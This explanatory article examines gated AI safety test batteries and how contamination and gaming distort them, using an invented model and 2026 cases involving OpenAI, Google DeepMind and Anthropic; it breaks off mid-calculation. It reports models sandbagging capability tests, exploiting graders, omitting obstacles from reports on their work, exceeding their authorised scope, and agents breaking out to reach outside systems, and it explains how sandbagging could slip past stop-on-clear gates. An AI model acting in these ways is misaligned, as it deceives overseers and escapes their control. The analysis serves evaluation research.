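# How Contaminated or Gamed Late-Stage Safety Tests Affect Gated AI Evaluation Batteries

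## Gated test batteries, contamination and gaming explained

AI developers usually run a battery of safety tests on a new model before releasing it. A battery is a set of tests on one model that together inform one decision, such as whether to release it. Developers often run a battery in stages and use the result of one stage to decide whether to run the next, which makes it a gated battery. A late-stage test is one that only some models reach, depending on their earlier results. It is usually slower, more expensive and more thorough than the earlier tests, so the consequences of a wrong result matter a good deal.

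Heron is an invented model whose developer has planned three stages of testing. The first is an automated screen, in which Heron answers a few hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses and a program marks the answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a real test of this sort, with 322 questions by PhD-level virologists. The second is an expert test, in which biologists spend several weeks trying to get Heron to help with dangerous work. The third is a pre-release alignment test, in which Heron does simulated office tasks that give it chances to deceive a supervisor or switch off a monitor, and the testers count how often it behaves as its developer intended.

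The screen and the expert test are both dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something harmful. A high score on either is a warning, whereas a high score on the alignment test is reassuring. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, makes the same distinction between capability, what a model can do when testers push it to the limit, and propensity, what it tends to do by default.

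Each of these tests measures a proxy for the harm rather than the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Nearly everything that can go wrong with a late-stage test comes from differences between the proxy and the harm it stands for.

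### Gates and the two stopping rules

A gate is a rule that uses a test result to decide whether testing, training or release continues. The rule needs a limit, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that developers should agree on it while designing the test rather than debate it during the evaluation. Anyone who picks the limit after seeing the score can pick one that the score meets. In ordinary software, a gate can be a few lines of code. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) prints one that checks each score of a new build against a rollback limit and then against a target.

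Suppose Heron's developer sets the limit on the automated screen at 60%. Whether a score above or below 60% stops the testing depends on which of two opposite stopping rules applies.

Under stop-on-fail, testing ends when a model fails an early test, and the developer holds the model back or reworks it. If Heron scores 70%, it fails and never reaches the biologists. If it scores 40%, it goes to the biologists and then to the alignment test, and the developer releases it to the public only if it passes every stage.

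Under stop-on-clear, testing ends when an early test raises no alarm. If Heron scores 70%, it goes on to the biologists. If it scores 40%, it goes straight to release without the expert test or the alignment test, whereas under the other rule the same score would lead to more scrutiny.

Medicine has long used both arrangements. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to combine a pair of results. Under "believe the positive", a positive on either test is enough for a diagnosis, and under "believe the negative", both tests must be positive. If a positive is a sign of danger in a model, stop-on-fail follows the first rule, since one alarm at any stage decides the result. Stop-on-clear follows the second, since an alarm stands only if the later tests confirm it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*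 compares the same two designs for COVID-19, with the second test going either to patients who tested positive on the first or to those who tested negative.

Stop-on-clear also has a weakness, which Fanshawe and colleagues note in the medical literature. If the first test misses the disease, the patient never gets the second one, however good it is. Similarly, if a Heron falls under the 60% limit by mistake, even an excellent team of biologists can't catch the error, because they never test it.

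The purpose of a late-stage test also depends on which of the two rules is used. Under stop-on-fail, only models that have looked harmless so far reach the test, which is meant to catch what the earlier stages missed. Under stop-on-clear, only models that have already looked suspicious reach it, and it is meant to confirm or dismiss that suspicion. If the biologists wrongly clear a model under stop-on-clear, they cancel a correct alarm.

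A developer can use both rules in one battery. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* combines them in a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers some way behind the leading companies. METR is a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under the policy, the developer first runs public benchmarks that take little effort to run. If the model stays below every limit and has had no special training on biological data, the developer may treat it as safe from catastrophic risk and skip the deeper tests, which is a stop-on-clear rule. If the model crosses any limit, fuller evaluations begin. If those cannot rule out a hazardous capability, the developer must put safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it has, which is close to stop-on-fail.

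A developer can also clear a model by comparing it with an older one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model already judged safe enough to release. If the developer ends testing when the new model passes this check, the check is a stop-on-clear gate with the older model's score as its limit, and any error in the older model's result carries over to the new one.

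Gates in a sequence can also differ in strictness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act through software tools, recommends starting with a replay of known failures and ending with a small, quickly reversible release and continuous monitoring. A system fails the early gate if it repeats any of the most serious known failures. Later gates use statistical limits on rare bad outcomes, and then monitoring for anomalies in use.

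### Why developers gate at all

Developers can't run every test on every model because some tests are expensive, slow or potentially harmful. Automated tests largely avoid these problems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes them as broad and reproducible but poor at capturing the back-and-forth of real misuse. To capture that, testers need expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the adversary, or a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help.

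Both require many people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on how many resources frequent human red-teaming takes, and RAND on the difficulty of recruiting participants for uplift trials and getting enough statistical power. Reading transcripts of what a model did can be expensive too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an outside review of agent transcripts by METR and Redwood Research that grew from two planned days on site to six and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits for AI-assisted analysis. That review followed an incident and was not a pre-release test, but it gives some idea of the cost of close reading.

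Time is a separate constraint. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that a novice may learn very different things from a model over days than over weeks or months, and that the longer studies may not be feasible before release.

Some tests are also hazardous to run. The same standard warns that laboratory tasks with dual-use materials may carry a higher risk of injury to participants. Computer tests can be hazardous too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run cyber evaluations with developers' protective filters switched off, because filters hide what a model can do, and with access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it too. Developers have good reason to create such conditions as rarely as possible.

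Stop-on-fail avoids further tests on a model that has already failed, while stop-on-clear avoids them on a model that looks harmless. If most of a developer's models are harmless, stop-on-clear saves much more effort. It also allows a better late-stage test. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, explains that the second test in a series can be more expensive and laborious because only patients with a positive first result take it. However, stop-on-clear relies heavily on the screen. METR concedes in its template that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, and sets the limits low to compensate.

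### Four ways a late result goes wrong

**Leaked items** are test questions or answers that reach the model. This can happen during training, when data collected from the web includes a published test, or during the test itself, when a model with internet access finds a worked solution. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. If Heron has seen the biologists' questions, it may look like an expert without being one.

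**Training on the measured signal.** Training can compromise a test even if none of its questions leak. Suppose Heron's developer trains it until an automated judge stops flagging its replies as deceptive. If the same judge then marks the alignment test, Heron will do well, whether it has become honest or has learned kinds of deception that the judge misses. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco expect any fixed safety benchmark to lose its signal as developers optimise their models to pass it.

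Contamination occurs when leaked test content, or training on the signal a test measures, changes a score without changing the property the test is meant to measure.

**A faulty environment or grader.** NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, says that tasks and scoring functions have to capture what the evaluator meant. If someone forgets to install a program that the task depends on, Heron fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. If the grader only looks for the word "success" in the output, Heron may pass without having done anything. Such faults can lower or raise scores without anyone intending it.

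**Gaming** means that a developer or a model improves the measured result without improving what is being measured. A developer could run the alignment test on a dozen versions of Heron and report the best result, or put little effort into drawing out its dangerous capabilities. Gasser and colleagues compare the risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. They add that a model can adapt to test conditions without a human telling it to.

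A model can game a test upwards or downwards. It goes upwards by exploiting a hole in the scoring, which Hamin and Edelman name grader gaming. It goes downwards by sandbagging, that is, by deliberately underperforming. According to Grey and Segerie, researchers have shown that they can make a language model do badly on dangerous-capability tests while it keeps its scores on general ones. (A model that recognises it is under test can also behave better for the occasion, a problem with a later section to itself.)

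Government testers mostly write about "cheating", which is narrower than gaming. Hamin and Edelman define it by its effect on the measurement. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the result. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it by the rules. A model cheats when it takes a shortcut that is out of scope or forbidden, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Neither definition clearly covers sandbagging, because a sandbagging model does not solve the task.

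The four faults partly overlap. A model that searches the web for an answer during a test is gaming the test, and the answer it finds is a leaked item. A flaw in a grader is a fault in the test, and a model that exploits the flaw is also gaming the test.

### What Goodhart's law covers

Once people or machines start working to improve their score on a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin (1996) with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern (1997) with popularizing it.

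Goodhart's law covers training on the measured signal and gaming, because both put optimization pressure on the score. It does not cover a missing program or a badly written grader, which give wrong results even without that pressure. Leaked items are harder to classify. Gasser and colleagues regard leakage as a product of competitive pressure and therefore as more or less inevitable. That seems right for public benchmarks on which companies compete for rank. It fits less well when a web crawler happens to pick up a biology test that the developer never tried to do well on, because the score is then wrong for a reason Goodhart's law does not cover.

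*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. It starts from a set-up that is very nearly a gate, in which a regulator cares about a goal but sees only a proxy for it, and permits whatever scores at or above some threshold on the proxy.

- In the *adversarial* mechanism, an agent with aims of its own works on the proxy. Sandbagging belongs here, and so does a developer's choice of the best of a dozen runs.
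- In the *causal* mechanism, the regulator's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Training Heron against the judge that will later mark it is an example.
- In the *extremal* mechanism, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as might happen with a test that its makers calibrated on much weaker models.
- In the *regressional* mechanism, the proxy is simply the goal plus some random noise. Whoever selects for high scores also selects for lucky noise.

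Regressional error occurs even without leaks, bugs or cheating. Models that pass an alignment test will on average be a little less aligned than their scores suggest, and models that pass a dangerous-capability test by scoring low will on average be a little more capable than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, so contamination and gaming add to an error that every gate already has.

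### Which way the error runs

A battery gives a false clearance when it passes a model that does not meet the safety requirement, and a false alarm when it stops or flags a model that does. These terms are clearer here than "false positive" and "false negative" because a high score is a bad sign on one kind of test and a good sign on the other. The same fault can therefore cause a false clearance on one kind of test and a false alarm on the other.

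| Fault in the late-stage test | Kind of test | Effect on the score | Mistake it tends to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Dangerous-capability | Too high | False alarm |
| Model exploits the grader | Dangerous-capability | Too high | False alarm |
| Sandbagging | Dangerous-capability | Too low | False clearance |
| Leaked items | Alignment | Too high | False clearance |
| Training on the measured signal | Alignment | Too high | False clearance |

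The table has no row for a faulty environment because one can raise or lower either score. It shows only tendencies, since a wrong score changes a decision only if it moves the model across the limit. If Heron can help with dangerous work, for example, leaked answers raise a score that was already over the limit, and the decision stays the same.

Leaked answers can even lead indirectly to false clearance. Suppose the developer discovers the leak, discards Heron's high score as worthless, and releases the model. The model may still have the capability, despite the leak. Discarding the score leaves the developer without a measurement, which is not the same as a good result.

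Sandbagging is probably the hardest fault in the table to notice. A tester who doubts a very good answer can search the transcript for the place where the model found the solution, but a deliberately bad answer can look just like an honest failure. Even without sandbagging, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Grey and Segerie observe, a test can show that a model has a capability but can never prove that it lacks one.

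## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gate their tests

All three developers use a form of stop-on-clear for dangerous capabilities. They start with tests that need fairly few resources, and a low enough result can end the testing. Their procedures after a high result differ. OpenAI also applies stop-on-fail rules to safeguards and, since the summer of 2026, to alignment. In all of these designs, people can override the scores to some degree.

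| Developer | Early test | Result that ends testing | Late evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated "Scalable Evaluations" | No score crosses its preset limit, and the Safety Advisory Group asks for nothing more | Expert red-teaming, laboratory studies, outside evaluations | Company leadership, on the group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | "Early warning" evaluations | No score reaches its alert threshold | Closer analysis of how near the model is to a dangerous level | Internal safety and governance councils |
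| Anthropic, before 2026 | A check for a notable gain in capability, then tests meant to rule a threshold out | No notable gain, or a convincing case that the model is below the threshold | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials, staff judgement | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High, while one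 that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help is Critical.

OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's framework applies to a new or updated deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with, so some models are never tested. Every frontier model meant for outside release is covered. But a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that OpenAI has already judged to be below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. A mistake about the original model can therefore carry over to versions derived from it, as it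 can when a developer clears a new model by comparing it with an older one.

OpenAI runs the Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of a proxy for the capability threshold, on every covered model before release. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI tries to test the model at its strongest, using the highest settings, the best supporting software available, and a version that refuses almost nothing. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's capabilities.

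The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. If no score has crossed its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action, which is the stop-on-clear gate. If the group needs more evidence, it can order a "Deep Dive", which may include expert red-teaming, biology lab work or tests by an outside evaluator. It can also decide that the model has crossed the threshold and move directly to safeguards.

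Suppose Heron, the invented model with a 60% limit on its automated screen, belonged to OpenAI. If Heron scored 40%, the group could end the testing there. If it scored 70%, the group could bring in the biologists or skip them and treat Heron as High. Skipping them removes the risk that a late test cancels a correct alarm.

The framework also mentions periodic deeper dives to check the Scalable Evaluations. These dives could catch a capability that the automated tests missed, which would otherwise get through a gate that stops testing after a clear result. But the framework sets no interval for them, and the group is free to recommend nothing further after a low score.

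#### Safeguards and alignment

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI staff write a second report, on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a different kind of deployment. This gate is close to stop-on-fail, because OpenAI does not release the model while the safeguards fall short.

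Most of the alignment evidence is used at this stage. To show that a High or Critical model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, OpenAI can argue that the model follows instructions reliably, that tests have found very few signs of deception, that monitoring would catch the model, or that it lacks the access it would need to do damage. Alignment tests are therefore late-stage tests in this framework, and they carry formal weight mainly for models that capability tests have already flagged. A model that sandbags its capability tests and scores below the limit may avoid both the Deep Dive and the required misalignment report.

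OpenAI partly addresses sandbagging by listing it as a research category and saying that testers should either find a method that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Both options depend on someone suspecting that the model is sandbagging.

#### Where judgement comes in

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than treating an indicative threshold as decisive. This discretion is sensible when a benchmark has leaked, because a rigid rule would force OpenAI to act on a score it knows to be wrong, but it also makes an inconvenient score easier to explain away. The group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

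OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. It notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot show that it has. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

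This practice is a useful defence against contamination, because a score that OpenAI discards over a leak doesn't count as a pass. The model stays under suspicion until someone runs a better test. But OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical in any category. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later, some training and evaluation had met the new standard, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier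 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It is unclear how much of this was due to the Astra assessment, because OpenAI was also reacting to a July incident in which its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

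In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra from "might be Critical" to "is Critical" on 1 September. Its evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks on known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On this set, Astra ran code on its targets much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

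Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser. Opening a file was enough for Astra's code to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These results make contamination a poor explanation for the Critical finding, because a model can't memorise an attack on a flaw that nobody has published. Even without the perfect ExploitBench score, OpenAI would still have had the two new flaws and the expert tests as evidence.

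OpenAI may also have been more likely to find the leak because the error could have made Astra seem more dangerous than it was. A false alarm would have cost the company money and caused weeks of delay, so it had a commercial as well as a scientific reason to look. It has no such commercial reason to look for a fault that makes a model seem safer than it is.

#### Did the Critical finding stop development?

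OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical. While that run was paused, it continued smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, which it had by then put in place.

This fits the wording of the framework, which calls for a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI both writes the specification and decides whether it is good enough. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but the update was still in preparation when Astra reached that level.

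#### The evidence for release

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to trick a model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would go beyond its assigned task. In one test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and the model could stop, look for a safer method, or exploit a badly configured system to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round it.

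Another test used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI's agents had been running when they broke into Hugging Face. The testers put tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure and watched whether the model would attack those instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

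A drop from 56% to zero could mean that Astra really is much more willing to stay within limits, or that training taught it to behave well in situations very like the test. These explanations are hard to tell apart when a developer builds a test around a recent failure while training against similar failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the launch on 3 September, addressed this more fully after it was amended six days later. OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training and how the test with tempting targets related to the training. It added that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and pointed to signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. OpenAI made these important qualifications after the release that the tests had helped to justify.

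On 22 September, OpenAI made a smaller correction to Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. HealthBench did not decide whether Astra was Critical, but the error remained in a published safety document for 19 days. A similar mistake in a test used to make a decision would have been found too late to change that decision.

Astra failed to clear the capability gate, but OpenAI released it because it judged that the model had cleared the safeguards gate. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work. The safeguards judgement relied heavily on alignment and refusal tests, where contamination makes a model look safer.

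### GPT-6.1 Astra and the new stage reviews

The Astra card also describes a new internal gate. Before staff could use Astra models widely as coding agents, the models had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations and then a period of restricted use. This stop-on-fail rule moves the alignment test from just before public release to before broad internal use.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an alignment result stopping a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. GPT-6 Astra had done well on nearly the same property only weeks earlier.

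Contamination would have tended to hide the problem here, the reverse of the ExploitBench case. OpenAI acted on the bad result, so the gate had some effect, but the case can't show how many models a flawed test might have let through.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and the company adjusted what they would refuse. A worse score on one alignment measure therefore does not automatically stop a release, and someone has to decide which failures are serious enough to do so.

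The same problem may have affected the biology capability tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level tests, whereas an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, but differences between the two sets of tests could also explain the gap. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology, so the lower scores did not free it from safeguards at that level. They could have mattered more for deciding whether it was approaching Critical.

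#### A framework under revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The documents for GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical thresholds.

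Constantin also reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An early misjudgement removed a later check, which is also the weakness of stop-on-clear.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluation with tools, at least for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated classifiers monitor the model's activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. When a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches the responsible teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, according to Help Net Security. This makes stopping the default, unlike in a screen that lets a model through when nothing is flagged.

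The GPT-6.2 documents also use new labels for the tests for AI self-improvement, dividing them into an "Initial Stage" and a "Secondary Stage". In the first, the model looks for the cause of failed experiments at OpenAI and writes faster programs for an OpenAI chip. In the second, it tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model, and compete on machine-learning problems. The names suggest that good results in the first stage lead to the second, but they don't show whether a poor first result would end the testing.

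#### Reviews before the next stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed another gate, this time during training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

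According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress when exceeded. A model with good test results could then fail because those results had become hard to trust. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, covers a model's development and release in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI concentrates on containing the model. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely, and at public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

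The order makes sense because a model gains access as it advances. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, explains that a model used inside the company may reach more of the internet, Slack messages, code repositories and internal systems. Keeping the model in a closed environment is no longer enough at that point, so OpenAI relies more on alignment. If the first review wrongly clears a misaligned model, the model therefore has more opportunities to act before the next review.

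An incident outside scheduled testing can also trigger a stop. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

These reviews are harder to reduce to a score than the Scalable Evaluations. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, that it bases its decisions on a combination of fixed tests, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour and may continue, change or pause a run depending on the trend. It also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations where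 a model misbehaves, then turns their findings into new fixed tests.

Broader evidence should make one corrupted test less dangerous, provided the sources don't all share the same fault. A model that has learned to avoid the monitors, for example, might look good both in training and in internal use. Combining several kinds of evidence also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. They can easily compare a score of 70% with a limit of 60%, but it is much harder to see how a committee weighed a bad audit against months of uneventful use.

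### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company periodically runs early warning evaluations to see how close its models are to these levels. It sets each evaluation's alert threshold below the critical level.

The gap between the alarm and the critical level allows for progress between tests. Without it, a model could pass one round and become dangerous before the next. The 2024 version aimed for a new round with every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

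If no score reaches an alert threshold, the model needs no closer assessment for that capability, so the design is stop-on-clear. If a score does reach one, staff assess how near the model is to the critical level, with outside experts where necessary, and prepare a response plan for internal councils to review. An alert does not by itself block release.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level and kept it available, while testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro later that year, Google again described a cyber alert and again placed the model below the critical level.

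The early warning was useful the first time because it gave Google time to prepare. If every new model triggers the warning, it no longer helps distinguish between them, and the decision depends almost entirely on the later analysis. A fault in that analysis could lead Google to dismiss a correct warning.

The low threshold protects against small errors in the early test. Suppose Heron's true score is 70%, but the testers fail to draw out its full abilities and record 63%. A 60% threshold would still flag Heron, but not if it deliberately scored 20%. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, so it only saves effort if the resource-intensive tests that follow are fairly rare.

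### Anthropic's tests for ruling a threshold out

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 2026, staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if its effective compute had grown fourfold in the relevant areas, or if it had gained six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and related methods. A model that was not notably more capable did not need the comprehensive assessment, so the check was a stop-on-clear gate.

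If the model needed the full assessment, Anthropic had to make a convincing case that the model was below the relevant capability threshold. If staff could not, the company had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

This means the developer has to prove that a model is weak to avoid stricter protections. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so.

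A test of this kind is informative mainly when a model does badly. If a biology exam is easier than the work needed to build a weapon, a model that fails the exam probably can't do the work, but a model that gets full marks may or may not be able to. Once models routinely get full marks, the developer can no longer use the exam to rule out that ability and has to find other evidence.

Anthropic encountered this problem with tests of AI research. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations, so they could no longer rule out the next autonomy threshold. Anthropic turned in part to a survey of its technical staff. None of the respondents concluded that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

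Relying on a survey made the late evidence a matter of opinion, though probably well-informed opinion. Survey answers can't leak into the training data in the ordinary way, and people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a short automated test misses. But the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and they are judging how it behaves in their own work, which may differ a good deal from what it could do with better tools.

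Version 3 of the policy, which took effect later the same month, changed what happens after a bad result. Anthropic now sets out its safety plans in roadmaps and assesses the overall risk from its models in Risk Reports. It also dropped its unconditional commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The decision to pause now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

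The old policy came closer to a stop-on-fail rule for safeguards, since the company was supposed to stop work if protections were missing, whatever other companies did. Under the new policy, the same evidence can lead to different decisions depending on the competition. That may be realistic if pausing alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead, but it means an accurate late-stage test no longer guarantees the response the old policy required.

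### Lighter evaluation under the EU Code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it normally calls for thorough testing of each serious risk, including tests by independent outside evaluators. However, it contains a gate that lets a developer leave out the outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

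An older model can serve as the reference only if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment process or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and what protections it has, and must have no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference between the two models, such as in design, capabilities or safeguards, that could reasonably increase the risk.

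This is a stop-on-clear rule of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes. Requiring every benchmark score to be equal or lower is fairly strict, since a single higher score rules out the lighter route. But the requirement gives little protection if a model deliberately underperforms on every benchmark, or if the developer makes the same mistake in each test.

Contamination of the reference model can also hide a new model's gains. Suppose an older model scored 65% on a biology benchmark because some of the answers had leaked into its training data, and would otherwise have scored 45%. A new model with a genuine score of 60% would then look weaker than the old one, although it is considerably more capable. The other two conditions might still trigger the outside evaluation, but only if the developer already knew of a relevant difference. Otherwise, the leak would cause the new model to miss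 that evaluation.

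## How one corrupted late test changes the release decision

Nobody appears to have published direct measurements of how corrupted late tests change release decisions. Simple arithmetic on error rates can still show how large the effect might be, and its size depends heavily on the stopping rule.

### Three tests that a model must pass

Suppose Heron's developer saves 100 versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training and wants to find out which ones it can release. Eighty are unsafe and 20 are safe, but the developer doesn't know this. The tests form a stop-on-fail chain, so each checkpoint takes the automated screen, then the expert test, then the alignment test, and drops out as soon as it fails one.

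A test's miss rate is the probability that an unsafe model passes it. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that a safe model fails it. An unsafe checkpoint clears the battery only if all three tests miss it, so

false-clearance rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

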